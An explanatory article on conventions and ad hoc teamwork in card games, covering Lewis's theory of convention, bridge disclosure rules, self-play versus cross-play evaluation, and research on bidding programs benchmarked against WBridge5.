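# Playing with and against unfamiliar conventions: ad hoc teamwork in bridge, Hanabi and similar games

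## Conventions, bridge bidding and the problem of unfamiliar players

Contract bridge and Hanabi are card games in which each player holds information that a partner needs, but may share it only through moves in the game. Players manage this by agreeing beforehand what certain moves will mean. A bridge player who bids two clubs, for instance, may be asking partner a question that has nothing to do with clubs. Such an agreement is called a convention. It gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and a different agreement could have worked as well. Regular partners build up many conventions. The DeepMind researchers Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* that some bridge partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes.

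Conventions work between people who have made the same agreements. A player who sits down with strangers has a partner who may give the same bid a different meaning, and two opponents with their own agreements. The problem of building an agent (the research term for any player, human or program) that copes with both has roots in philosophy, game theory and computer science.

### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

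The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says it is arguably still the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which several people each choose an action, the outcome depends on everyone's choices, and more than one combination would suit everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants. Neither cares which, but they have forgotten to say where they will meet.

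| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. Both matching cells are equilibria, meaning that neither friend could do better by changing restaurant alone, and their payoffs are the same. If each friend tosses a coin, they meet half the time and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. If both habitually go to Luigi's, or both to Fabio's, they get 1 every time. But if one habitually goes to Luigi's and the other to Fabio's, they get 0 every time, so two conventions that work well when shared can be worse in combination than no convention at all.

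Lewis's definition, in its refined form, concerns a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want universal conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. Finally there has to be an alternative, a different regularity that they would have wanted to follow on the same terms. All of this must be common knowledge in the group: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.)

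Conventions can arise without explicit agreement. One of Lewis's examples is the telephone system of Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume the call, exactly one person had to ring back, because both got a busy signal if both tried. Residents settled into a pattern in which the original caller rang back. This gave the two people different roles, much as a bridge agreement has one partner ask and the other answer. The pattern was also slightly better than the alternatives, since the original caller was more likely to have the number to hand, so competing conventions need not be equally good. New residents learned the pattern by being told about it or from experience, and a bridge program can learn the conventions of a new pair of opponents in the same two ways.

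Critics have objected to nearly every clause of the definition. One objection that matters for card games, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman's view that arbitrariness comes in degrees. That seems right for bridge. Two strangers might well arrive independently at opening one spade to show a hand with long spades, but they would almost certainly not arrive at opening one club to show any strong hand, regardless of its clubs.

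### A bridge auction

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, North–South against East–West. Each player holds 13 cards that nobody else can see. The auction comes before the play, but it can be understood only in terms of the play, which consists of 13 tricks. In each trick, every player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if possible, and the highest card of that suit wins unless somebody has played a trump.

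In the auction, players take turns making calls. A bid is a call that names a number from one to seven and either a trump suit or "notrump". It is an offer to win six more tricks than the number, so four spades is an offer to win ten tricks with spades as trumps. Each bid must outrank the one before, first by number and then in the order clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, notrump. There are 35 bids, and pass, double (which in its plain sense raises the stakes on the opponents' bid) and redouble bring the total to 38 possible calls. Three passes in a row after a bid end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract. The side that made it scores points for winning the promised tricks and loses points for falling short.

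There are about 635 billion different 13-card hands, so each call has to cover an enormous number of them. Players therefore summarize their hands, usually measuring strength in high-card points, with four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack, which makes 40 in the pack. Two partners with about 25 points between them and eight or more cards in hearts or spades can usually win ten tricks. They want to find out whether they have such a combination because a contract of four hearts or four spades earns a large bonus that a contract of two or three does not. Lockhart and colleagues explain that this bonus makes it worthwhile to spend the low early bids on exchanging information. A partnership's bidding system is the whole set of agreements that give its calls meaning.

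Here is a short auction. South opens, and North and South play a common style of system.

| Player | Call | Meaning agreed with partner |
|---|---|---|
| South | 1 notrump | Evenly spread suits, 15 to 17 points |
| West | Pass | Nothing worth bidding |
| North | 2 clubs | Do you have four hearts or four spades? |
| East | 3 diamonds | A weak hand with many diamonds |
| South | 3 spades | I have four spades |
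| West | Pass | Nothing worth bidding |
| North | 4 spades | Enough for the bonus |

Three passes follow and South must win ten tricks. South's opening bid describes South's hand quite precisely. North bids two clubs to ask whether South has at least four hearts or four spades, a convention called Stayman, and may have hardly any clubs. South would normally answer two diamonds (neither suit), two hearts or two spades, but East's bid of three diamonds makes all three answers too low to be legal. North and South now need an agreement about what pass, double and three spades mean after an interruption, and a pair who met ten minutes ago may well not have one.

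Suppose instead that East had passed and that South had learned bridge from players who used two clubs, in reply to one notrump, to show a weak hand with long clubs. South would pass. Although both partners would have bid correctly by the systems they knew, they would play in clubs, where they might hold four or five of the thirteen cards, and would miss the bonus in spades.

In a team match, two teams play the same deals at two tables. Each team sits North–South at one table and East–West at the other, so most of the luck of the deal cancels out. If one team bids four spades and makes it for 420 points, while the other stops in two spades and wins the same ten tricks for 170, the difference is 250 points. A fixed scale converts such differences into International Match Points (IMPs), and 250 points is worth 6 IMPs. The scale flattens as differences grow, which limits how much one disastrous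 deal can affect the match.

Research on bidding programs usually leaves out the play of the cards. Instead, a computer works out the double-dummy score, which is the result if all four players had played perfectly with every card visible. Lockhart and colleagues give two reasons why this is a slightly different game from real bridge. Real players cannot see every card, so their results vary from the ideal. A detailed auction also helps the opponents, who use what they heard when they defend. Lockhart and colleagues cite a statistical study by a world-class player that found expert results close to double-dummy ones on average. The help a detailed auction gives opponents is harder to dismiss in research about opponents, because double-dummy scoring does not penalize a program for revealing too much to them.

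### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together, with no opponents, to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, running from 1 to 5, for a top score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everybody's hand except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. There are too few hints to identify every card, so experienced groups give them extra meanings. In one group, a hint that touches a single card means "play this now", while in another the same hint may mean "keep this, we shall need it". A newcomer who knows the rules but reads "keep this" as "play this now" will play the card wrongly, and three such mistakes end the game.

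### What bridge players must disclose

Bridge partners may not keep their conventions secret. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, which the Polish bridge federation publishes in English as PZBS's *Partnership Understandings*, gives every partnership a duty to make its understandings available to its opponents. Agreements that partners never put into words count too. The English Bridge Union is equally plain: EBU's *Blue Book* (2022) requires full disclosure even of practices that have simply grown out of playing together. (These are the Laws of 2017. The World Bridge Federation invited suggestions for a new edition in WBF's *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (2022), but Bridge Great Britain still names the 2017 Laws in its regulations for matches due in 2027.)

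The purpose, according to Lockhart and colleagues, is to ensure that opponents can draw correct inferences from the calls they hear and adapt their own system in response. For example, a pair who know that two clubs is only a question can agree that doubling it shows clubs, but they could hardly do so if they found out after the deal.

Partnerships disclose their agreements both before and during play. Before play, they do this mainly through the convention card (the Laws call it a system card), a standard form that lists their principal agreements. *Convention card*, a bridge club's guide on a University of Toronto site, says that the card tells opponents what a partnership plays and that filling it in makes partners sort out what they think they have agreed. During the auction, an opponent may look at the card when it is their turn to call. The players whose card it is normally may not,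 because the Laws treat it as an aid to memory. Opponents may also ask what a call means, and the partner of the player who made it must then disclose everything they know about it from the partnership's agreements or shared experience. They need not explain inferences from general knowledge of the game. Human opponents can easily do without such explanations, but this is harder for a program that lacks the general knowledge.

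Organisers can also forbid agreements that many players would struggle to follow, so players have less adapting to do. Most events, for instance, ban "strong pass" systems, in which a player with a good hand opens by passing.

Players disclose their agreements, but their cards may not match them. PZBS's text of Law 40 lets a player depart from the announced system without warning anyone, provided that partner has no more reason to expect it than the opponents do. If a player does this repeatedly, partner will start to allow for it, and the habit then becomes an agreement that the partnership must disclose.

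Much of the research on computer bidding has ignored these rules. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that they did too, like earlier researchers, although one of their two tasks indirectly brought them back within the rules. They trained an agent to partner WBridge5, a program by Yves Costel that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times. The version in their data bids by the Standard American Yellow Card, a simple published system that the American Contract Bridge League devised in the 1980s and that casual partners often use online.

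### Cooperating without prior agreement

Cooperating with new teammates without prior coordination is called ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces the subject back at least fifteen years and cites Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken's 2005 work on impromptu robot soccer teams. In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues formalized the problem as the challenge of creating an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which they can each contribute.

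The survey sets out three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to arrange roles or train jointly with its teammates. It cannot directly change how they behave, though its actions may influence them and they may be able to learn. All of them share a common goal, though they may also have private goals. The first assumption still lets the agent know something about its teammates in advance, so two strangers who agree to play "Yellow Card" are close to the definition, because such a brief agreement leaves a lot unsettled. Mirsky and colleagues also list Hanabi's hints as an example of a communication protocol that the players know from the start. That is true of a hint's literal content, but a stranger does not know the extra meaning that a group has given it.

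Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players always receive identical rewards and researchers test an agent by pairing it with agents from a separately trained population. Researchers usually focus on the first meeting, with no practice games. Hanabi meets the reward condition because all players share a score, whereas in bridge only the two partners do.

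Research on this subject tests agents in two ways. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, and in cross-play, it plays with separately trained agents. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what a player has seen, and J(π, π′) is the average score when policies π and π′ play together. The self-play score of π is then J(π, π). The scores for all pairings in a population of agents form a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal. For one agent that always goes to Luigi's and one that always goes to Fabio's, the diagonal entries are both 1 and the other two are 0. Judged by self-play alone, both agents would seem to have solved the problem.

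An agent trained only through self-play resembles the members of an isolated society that the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined in an objection to Lewis, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They believe that their language is the only possible one, but they are still following a convention, even though they have never met anyone who follows a different one.

The same gap appears in bridge. Lockhart and colleagues trained one bidding agent to partner itself and another to partner WBridge5. When each agent partnered a copy of itself against two copies of WBridge5, the first won by 0.85 IMPs a deal and the second by 0.56. When each partnered WBridge5 instead, the first improved on WBridge5 by only 0.12 and the second by 0.48. The two scales measure different things, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but the first agent ranked higher when partnering itself and lower when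 partnering WBridge5.

### Conventions as compatibility classes

Lewis's definition depends on what people expect and prefer, and neither is easy to find in a trained neural network. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a paper on training agents to discover which conventions a partner can follow, define conventions by scores alone. A convention in their April 2026 version is a set of policies, and a system of conventions is a collection of such sets that passes two tests. For two policies π and π′ in the same set,

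J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and for two policies in different sets,

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

where ε is zero or a small positive number and δ is larger than ε. Put in words, partners from the same class lose at most ε compared with what the weaker of them scores in self-play, and partners from different classes lose at least δ. In the restaurant game ε is 0 and δ is 1. Two classes may score equally well in self-play and still be incompatible, which was Lewis's point about arbitrariness.

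Using the weaker self-play score as the baseline is sensible, because otherwise an expert and a beginner who shared every agreement would count as incompatible merely because the beginner plays badly. But the definition, somewhat awkwardly, relies on averages. Two bridge players who disagree about one rare call may lose so little over thousands of deals that they fall in the same class, and they will discover the disagreement only on the deal where it loses them many points.

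Not every population divides neatly into classes, either. Suppose policies A, B and C each score 10 in self-play. A and B together score 9.5, as do B and C, but A and C together score 8. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 2, A and C must go in different classes. B is too compatible with each of them to be in a different class from either, but it cannot be in both classes. In the April version, Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that training may produce such populations. In the revised version of October 2026, they drop the two bounds from the definition and let conventions overlap, because an adaptive policy can follow several of them. A player who knows both the Yellow Card and a Polish system would belong to both classes. The stricter definition is still useful for describing precisely what goes wrong between partners who cannot adapt.

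### Partners and opponents

Every bridge deal contains two versions of the problem. With a partner, the agent has to understand and be understood. An agent that reads every call correctly but replies in its own system will still end up in the wrong contract, so it has to choose its calls by what partner will take them to mean. Partner also wants the exchange to succeed and suffers equally when it fails, which makes this Lewis's setting with a population of two.

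Opponents are not part of that population. The agent has to understand their calls, but it cannot change what they understand by each other's calls, and it does not need to make itself understood to them beyond giving the explanations that the Laws require. Opponents gain whatever the agent loses, so they have no reason to help it beyond what the Laws require, and good reason to exploit any mistake they notice. If West takes North's two clubs for real clubs, West may misjudge where the clubs are for the rest of the deal and give North and South extra tricks.

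Game theory treats opponents and partners differently. Lockhart and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a pair of policies that neither player can improve alone must already be optimal. An agent that has found such a policy is safe against any opponent, familiar or not. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, since they have many pairs of policies that neither partner can improve alone, some much worse than others and many incompatible with each other. Bridge is a contest between two sides, but each side is two people who cannot see each other's cards. Any guarantee would therefore apply only to a partnership following one joint plan, which a player who has just met their partner does not yet have.

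An agent also has more reason to trust its partner's calls than its opponents'. A partner who departs from the agreed system is usually making a mistake or taking a gamble, and both partners suffer if it goes wrong. Opponents may legally depart from their system to mislead the agent, so an agent that has read their convention card perfectly and takes every call literally is especially easy to fool.

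## Deciding whether one shared system is enough

The simplest way to deal with unfamiliar conventions is to rule them out. A researcher can have every player in an experiment use the Yellow Card bidding system, so that everyone at the table knows what each call means. The alternative is to let players bring their own systems, as human tournaments do, and build an agent that can handle the variety. That takes much more work, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is worth doing.

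### The case for a single system

A pair may score well at bridge because they judge their hands well, because they have a good system, or sometimes only because the opponents misunderstood a bid. When all four players use the same system, differences in results come mostly from judgement. Lockhart and colleagues took advantage of this when one of them, an expert player, partnered both their agent and WBridge5. The expert reported that the agent kept to the Yellow Card and that the two programs differed in judgement, not in system. If each program had used its own system, even an expert would have struggled to separate the effects of judgement and system.

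A shared system also removes the need for disclosure, because all the players already know what every call means. Nobody can profit from a secret meaning, and the researcher does not need to write software that explains bids to opponents. A shared system also keeps training data consistent. Lockhart and colleagues' agents began by imitating WBridge5's bidding in a large set of recorded deals, which works only if all the records use the same conventions. If two hearts showed a weak hand in half the deals and a strong one in the rest, the network would learn a mixture that no partnership plays.

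Supporters of a single system can also point out that bridge organisers already ban some agreements so that opponents don't have to adapt to them. Allowing only the Yellow Card takes the same idea further. Many casual partnerships online already use the Yellow Card, so an agent that bids it well will have plenty of partners.

This is a strong case for starting with one system but a weaker one for stopping there. The authorities' rules give little support for stopping at one. In most events, they ban a few unusual methods, permit many others, and require convention cards because players of different permitted systems will meet.

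### What a mixed field does to the scores

The same call can have opposite meanings in two systems. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, mention an opening bid of two hearts, which historically showed a very strong hand with hearts and now shows a weak hand with long hearts. Suppose some opponents play system A, in which a certain call shows weakness, and others play system B, in which it shows strength. The agent calls next and can double or pass. The average results in IMPs, using invented but plausible figures, are as follows.

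| | Opponents play A (weak) | Opponents play B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Double** | +3 | −5 |
| **Pass** | 0 | 0 |

One agent always doubles. Another reads the opponents' convention card, doubles against A and passes against B. If everybody plays A, both agents score 3, and a researcher could run a million deals without finding any difference between them. If 30 per cent of opponents play B, the averages are

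always double: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.6

read the card: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1

More generally, if a share p of the field plays B, always doubling earns 3 − 8p and reading the card earns 3 − 3p. Once p exceeds 3/8, an agent that cannot read cards should always pass, for a score of 0. Reading the card therefore helps most when p is 3/8, where it gains almost 1.9 IMPs each time the call comes up. It gains nothing when the whole field plays one system.

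A test with a single system can even rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose the card-reading agent mistakes one system for the other a tenth of the time. When everybody plays A, it sometimes passes when it should double, so it scores 2.7 and looks worse than the agent that always doubles. In the mixed field, it scores 1.74 and the agent that always doubles scores 0.6. The card-reading agent would have to misread about 42 per cent of its opponents for the two scores in the mixed field to be equal.

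How much this matters depends on how often such calls occur. If this one comes up once in fifty deals, the advantage of 1.5 IMPs in the mixed field averages out to 0.03 IMPs a deal, and Tian and colleagues say that people in computer bridge start to take a margin seriously at about 0.1. A builder could reasonably ignore one such disagreement, but two systems usually differ in more than one call, and the losses add up.

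### Eight years of results against WBridge5

Most research on bridge bidding has reported a program's margin over the same opponent, WBridge5, because it is free and strong. The programs tested have not always used the same bidding system, though.

In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) gave a neural network only the cards and had it develop a bidding system with itself as partner. Their best agent's final contracts fell an average of 2.70 IMPs short of the best available, compared with 3.00 for WBridge5. The two did not play head-to-head, because opponents always passed in these auctions. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) moved to full auctions, in which both sides bid. *Simple is Better* (Gong, Jiang and Tian, 2020) described an agent that learned full auctions purely by playing itself.

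Tian and colleagues then addressed a weakness of learning one policy at a time. If only one partner adopts a better meaning for a bid, results get worse because the other still interprets it the old way. Their method searches for changes that both partners make together. Lockhart and colleagues started by imitating WBridge5, as described above. In *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, Kita and colleagues (2024) reported the largest margin of all, using a well-chosen combination of existing methods.

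| Work | Margin over WBridge5 (IMPs a deal) |
|---|---|
| Yeh and Lin | +0.30 (difference in average shortfall; opponents always pass) |
| Rong and colleagues | +0.25 |
| Gong and colleagues | +0.41 ± 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues | +0.63 ± 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | +0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Kita and colleagues | +1.24 ± 0.19 |

Lockhart and colleagues list a later version of Yeh and Lin's work at +0.20. For scale, Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs a deal.

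Some of the apparent progress in the table is surely real, but the rows are less comparable than they look, even though comparability is the best reason for sharing an opponent. Rong and colleagues note that users can select which conventions WBridge5 plays, so its name does not identify a system. Lockhart and colleagues compared their agents with a WBridge5 that bid the Yellow Card, whereas Kita and colleagues faced one that bid its own native system. Bridge also has four scoring tables with different bonuses and penalties. Earlier teams mixed them, while Lockhart and colleagues used only the one with the smallest scores, which probably reduced their margin. The number of deals ranged from 64 to 20,000. Kita and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate the result that Gong and colleagues had claimed.

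### The best team is not the best partner

All the margins in that table come from agents partnering themselves. Lockhart and colleagues scored their agents as partners for WBridge5 using deals bid by four copies of that program. They replaced each copy in turn with the agent, recorded how much the result improved for that player's side, and added up the changes over the four seats. A positive score means the agent is a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 is.

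Both agents compared earlier started from a network that imitates WBridge5. The compatible agent practised with a frozen copy of that network as its partner, so it could not stray far from WBridge5's system. The partnership agent practised with itself, so both partners could drift from the system together. Each agent could bid straight from its network or first run a search, simulating how the auction might continue after each candidate call.

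| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | As a team |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained to be compatible, network only | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Trained to be compatible, with search | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Trained for its own partnership, network only | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Trained for its own partnership, with search | +0.12 | +0.85 |

Anyone who chose an agent by the last column alone would pick the wrong partner for WBridge5, and probably for a person. Search added 0.28 to the partnership agent's score as a team but only 0.01 to its score as WBridge5's partner, whereas it added 0.20 to both scores for the compatible agent. Lockhart and colleagues observe that search helps most when the simulated partner bids like the real one. The partnership agent simulated a partner like itself even when playing with WBridge5, so search helped it very little there.

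One result in the table supports shared systems, though. Even the agent trained for its own partnership was a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than WBridge5 itself. Lockhart and colleagues attribute this perhaps surprising result to the strong starting policy and the small steps by which training changed it. So an agent that starts with a common system can keep much of its compatibility even when it isn't trained to. They have no partner scores for the earlier agents, but one that invented its system from scratch would presumably do badly.

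### Winning by being misunderstood

Yeh and Lin's network invented its bidding system from nothing. In their table of opening bids, one diamond shows at least five hearts, one heart shows at least five spades, and one spade shows 16 or more points with evenly spread suits. In the Yellow Card, each of these bids promises some length in the suit it names. The network's bids misled nobody, because its opponents never bid. But if an agent with such a system played against WBridge5 in a full auction, it could mislead its opponent. WBridge5 has no convention card to consult, so it would take one diamond to show diamonds and might well bid hearts, the opener's best suit. The agent would then gain IMPs that it could not have gained from opponents who knew what the bid meant.

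Lockhart and colleagues raise this worry about the earlier work, which trained agents without reference to human bidding. Such agents may have gained points by "confusing" WBridge5 with conventions it did not expect, which the disclosure rules would forbid in the real game. Tian and colleagues had partly conceded the point. They call the comparison slightly unfair, because WBridge5 conforms to human convention while their agent "can be creative". (They also point out that WBridge5 bids with real card play in mind, not double-dummy scores.)

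Neither group measured how many of the earlier IMPs came from confusion, and the effect may not be large. An agent that has only played against itself has not learned the Yellow Card, so it will misread WBridge5's bids just as WBridge5 misreads the agent's. Either side could gain more from the confusion on a given deal. Still, an agent that wins under these conditions has shown something different from what bridge players mean by good bidding.

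Lockhart and colleagues ran a partial check on their own agents. On roughly 20 per cent of deals, one side made no bid whichever programs were playing, so the other side's agent could not have gained by exploiting WBridge5's bidding. The agents' best scores on these deals were +0.37 as a team and +0.24 as WBridge5's partner. They conclude that the agents bid better than WBridge5 and do not merely exploit its weaknesses.

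That seems right, but a fifth of the deals at +0.37 contributes only about 0.07 of the overall team margin of 0.85. More than nine-tenths of the margin comes from the other deals, which average about 0.97, and the check does not show how much of that comes from better bidding rather than from confusing the opponents. As Lockhart and colleagues say, smaller scores are to be expected on the quiet deals, because there is less scope for interesting bidding when one side stays silent. Their agents also had the least to gain from confusion, because they stayed close to the Yellow Card. The check did not cover the agents of Gong and of Tian, which are under more suspicion. The objection does not apply to Yeh and Lin's result, despite their peculiar system, because all of it comes from deals on which the opponents pass.

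### Two players of the same system

Requiring one system would remove most of this confusion. It would not make the players alike, because a system leaves many decisions open.

A hand with 16 points, five hearts and the other suits divided three, three and two fits two opening bids in Yeh and Lin's summary of the Yellow Card. One heart shows at least 12 points and five hearts, and one notrump shows 15 to 17 points and evenly spread suits. A player who always opens one heart on such hands will not suspect five hearts when a new partner opens one notrump, so the pair may miss a good heart contract even though both know the Yellow Card perfectly.

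Yeh and Lin argue that overlaps like this are unavoidable in human systems. People have to memorize the rules, so the rules must be simple, and simple rules often recommend conflicting but legitimate bids for the same hand. Professional partners spend a great deal of time practising together to settle such cases, but two strangers who have agreed on "Yellow Card" have not. Rong and colleagues make the same criticism of the rules that human designers write for bridge programs, and add that the rules cannot cover every situation. Complete coverage is hardly possible, since Tian and colleagues count some 10<sup>47</sup> possible auctions. The interrupted Stayman auction described earlier is fairly ordinary, yet many partnerships would have no agreement for it.

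The expert in the experiment by Lockhart and colleagues encountered these differences. Compared with WBridge5, the agent was slightly more aggressive when both sides were bidding. It also preferred short, direct auctions, which are less likely to go wrong when two partners interpret a bid slightly differently. The expert was told to choose the calls they would make with an unfamiliar expert partner who plays the same system, which implies that the system does not decide every call.

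An agent that knows the system thoroughly still has something to learn about each person who plays it, because small differences can hurt results. The network that imitated WBridge5 predicted 93.9 per cent of its calls correctly, so they differed on about one call in sixteen. As WBridge5's partner, the network lost 0.12 IMPs a deal, though some of the differing calls were no doubt mistakes rather than differences of style.

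### Opponents that never change

Another problem with using a single fixed opponent is that an agent can become good at beating that opponent in particular. In one version of their training, Lockhart and colleagues used the imitation of WBridge5 as the simulated opponent. The resulting agents did well against the imitation but not against WBridge5 itself, apparently because they had learned to exploit flaws that only the imitation had.

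Tian and colleagues tested versions of their agent against one opponent and against several. They trained each version to run the joint search in a different proportion of practice games, and selected the best model of each by its score against a single baseline program. The versions that searched in 1 per cent and 5 per cent of games scored +0.71 and +0.70 against the baseline. They scored +0.47 and +0.66 against ten other programs that had learned independently by the same method. The error on each figure is 0.11, so the second gap is only suggestive, but a researcher who had tested against the baseline alone would have had no reason to prefer either version.

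The most publicized bridge match of recent years kept the opposition about as constant as possible. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI pitted its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. According to Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, always as declarer, the player who tries to make the contract and also controls partner's cards. Two robots defended. NooK then played against the same robots and beat the champions' results by a substantial margin. There was no bidding, and the contract was always three notrump.

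This was a clean comparison of declarers, because all nine players faced the same defenders and no difference of system could affect the outcome. But none of them had to interpret an opponent's bid or agree on anything with a partner. Noam Brown, an AI researcher at Meta, objected that bidding is the hardest part of the game and that playing with adaptable humans is much harder than playing with a fixed bot (Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*).

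A standard problem in card play shows how a fixed bot can give away information about its hand. Declarer is missing four cards in a suit, including the queen and the jack, and the defender on the right plays the queen on the first round. Initially, that defender was about equally likely to hold the queen alone as to hold just the queen and jack. A defender who chooses at random between the two would have played the queen only half the time, so the queen is now about twice as likely to have been alone. But if the defender always plays the queen when holding both, the odds stay roughly even, and if the jack appears instead, declarer can be certain that this defender does not have the queen.

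A declarer who has learned a robot's habit can exploit it repeatedly, but loses that advantage against opponents with different habits. NooK played 800 deals against the same two robots, so the results cannot show how much of its margin came from knowing their habits and would disappear against other opponents.

### Whether newer work still relies on WBridge5

WBridge5 remains the usual standard in research on bidding. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* describes another agent that combines imitation, self-play and search, and reports a win over WBridge5 as its main result. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had language models write search programs intended to play almost any game. The only outside opponent they used for bridge was WBridge5 at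 its default setting.

These general programs lost badly, scoring between 5 and 16 per cent on average and losing roughly 1,250 to 2,100 points a deal, depending on the design and the amount of search. The worst version lost more than 5,000 points a deal because it kept bidding on to contracts for all thirteen tricks that it could not make. Playing against one fixed opponent is enough to expose a fault like that, so a builder at this stage has little reason to worry about unfamiliar conventions and is right to work with a shared system.

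Some papers test more widely. *LeadGenius* (2026) deals with the opening lead, the first card played, which a defender has to choose largely from the evidence of the auction. Its program outperformed both WBridge5 and tournament-level human experts. *CATArena* (2025) has no fixed opponent. AI coding agents write programs for several games, including bridge, and revise them over a series of competitive rounds, so the opponents keep changing. But unless the rules of such a tournament make programs explain their bids, it could reward confusing conventions even more than a match against WBridge5 does.

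Researchers disagree about whether the margins over WBridge5 amount to progress. The gains on uncontested deals are real in the simplified game that bidding researchers play. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025), a paper on solving bridge deals with all the cards visible, is therefore too harsh, at least for that game, when it states that "virtually no progress has been made in Bridge bidding" since a 1996 algorithm. But Kita and colleagues, who report the largest margin, also doubt that WBridge5 is a good enough benchmark, and they want tests with more diverse bidding systems. A builder can first get the agent to bid one system well, since its faults are easiest to find there, and then add opponents and partners with other systems until the ranking of the candidate agents stops changing.

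## Recording the agreements opponents disclose

People can learn their opponents' system by reading a convention card and asking questions about it, but a program can do little with the card or the answers until somebody has turned the words into numbers, rules or training data.

### A month's notice

At the World Computer-Bridge Championship, first held in 1997, the developers recorded their opponents' agreements themselves. Levy's *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* describes the 2005 event in Estoril, Portugal, where six programs competed. Each developer had to submit a convention card a month ahead. The others spent that month entering the card's conventions into their own programs and writing defences to them, so the programs needed few explanations during play. When the rules required an explanation, somebody typed it in by hand.

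A deal from that year's final, between the programs Jack and WBridge5, shows why this mattered. At both tables West opened one diamond, North doubled, and East bid three clubs. Jack's three clubs showed both diamonds and clubs, while WBridge5's showed 8 to 10 points and let partner pass. A program that interpreted its opponents' bid by its own convention would have been wrong at either table. WBridge5 bid five hearts over Jack's five diamonds and made it. At the other table Jack doubled five clubs, which also made, and WBridge5 gained 15 IMPs. Levy comments that Jack was less likely to bid five hearts because it had no information that its opponents had a good fit in two suits.

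The organisers also kept developers' work manageable by limiting what they had to enter. For the 2002 championship, ACBL's *Allowable Systems and Conventions* ruled out all artificial opening bids at the one level and non-standard methods that would need extensive programming by opponents. These rules excluded some systems that human experts commonly play.

*GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) gives one rough measure of how much hand-entered explanations help. Ginsberg tested the program GIB, introduced in 1998, on 180 problems in playing a contract. It solved 100. It solved 116 when given more time, twice as many sample deals, and hand-entered explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. The three changes seemed to help equally, so the explanations accounted for about five of the 16 extra problems solved. That is a modest gain, though the problems were chosen to test card play.

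### Constraints and rules

The simplest way to record a call's meaning is to list a minimum and maximum for points and for the length of each suit. This takes ten numbers, which a person can check at a glance, and a program can easily deal random hands that fit them. But one set of ranges cannot accurately describe a call that shows either of two hand types. For example, some pairs open two diamonds to show a weak hand with six hearts or six spades. Any set of ranges wide enough for both types also admits hands with neither six-card suit, so the program needs two sets. Ranges also don't record which call a player prefers when a hand fits more than one.

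Bridge Base Online (BBO), a large site for playing bridge, has a file format called Full Disclosure for recording bidding agreements. *FD File Format* (Left2Right, 2010), a guide on the site's forum, explains it field by field. Each record covers one sequence of calls and gives the seat, the vulnerability (which scoring table applies), whether the last call is artificial, how far it obliges partner to continue, and the possible lengths of the suit it names. Points and the other three suits have no fields, so they go into free text at the end, which is fine for human opponents but which a program would have to interpret.

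A rule database can hold more, since its rules state which call to make with a given kind of hand in a given kind of auction, and can include exceptions and an order of preference. GIB also uses its rules in reverse, to infer hands from the auction. It deals hands that fit the constraints, then discards those on which its rules would have produced a different auction. Ginsberg points out that this depends on GIB having a reasonable understanding of the opponents' methods.

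Databases like this take a lot of work to build. By Ginsberg's count, Meadowlark Bridge had about 7,300 rules, GIB about 3,000, and Q-Plus Bridge 2,500, which took up 40,000 lines of specialized code. The totals are a poor guide to which program covered more, because one rule in one program's language may cover what takes several rules in another's. Ginsberg had no doubt that all of the databases contained errors.

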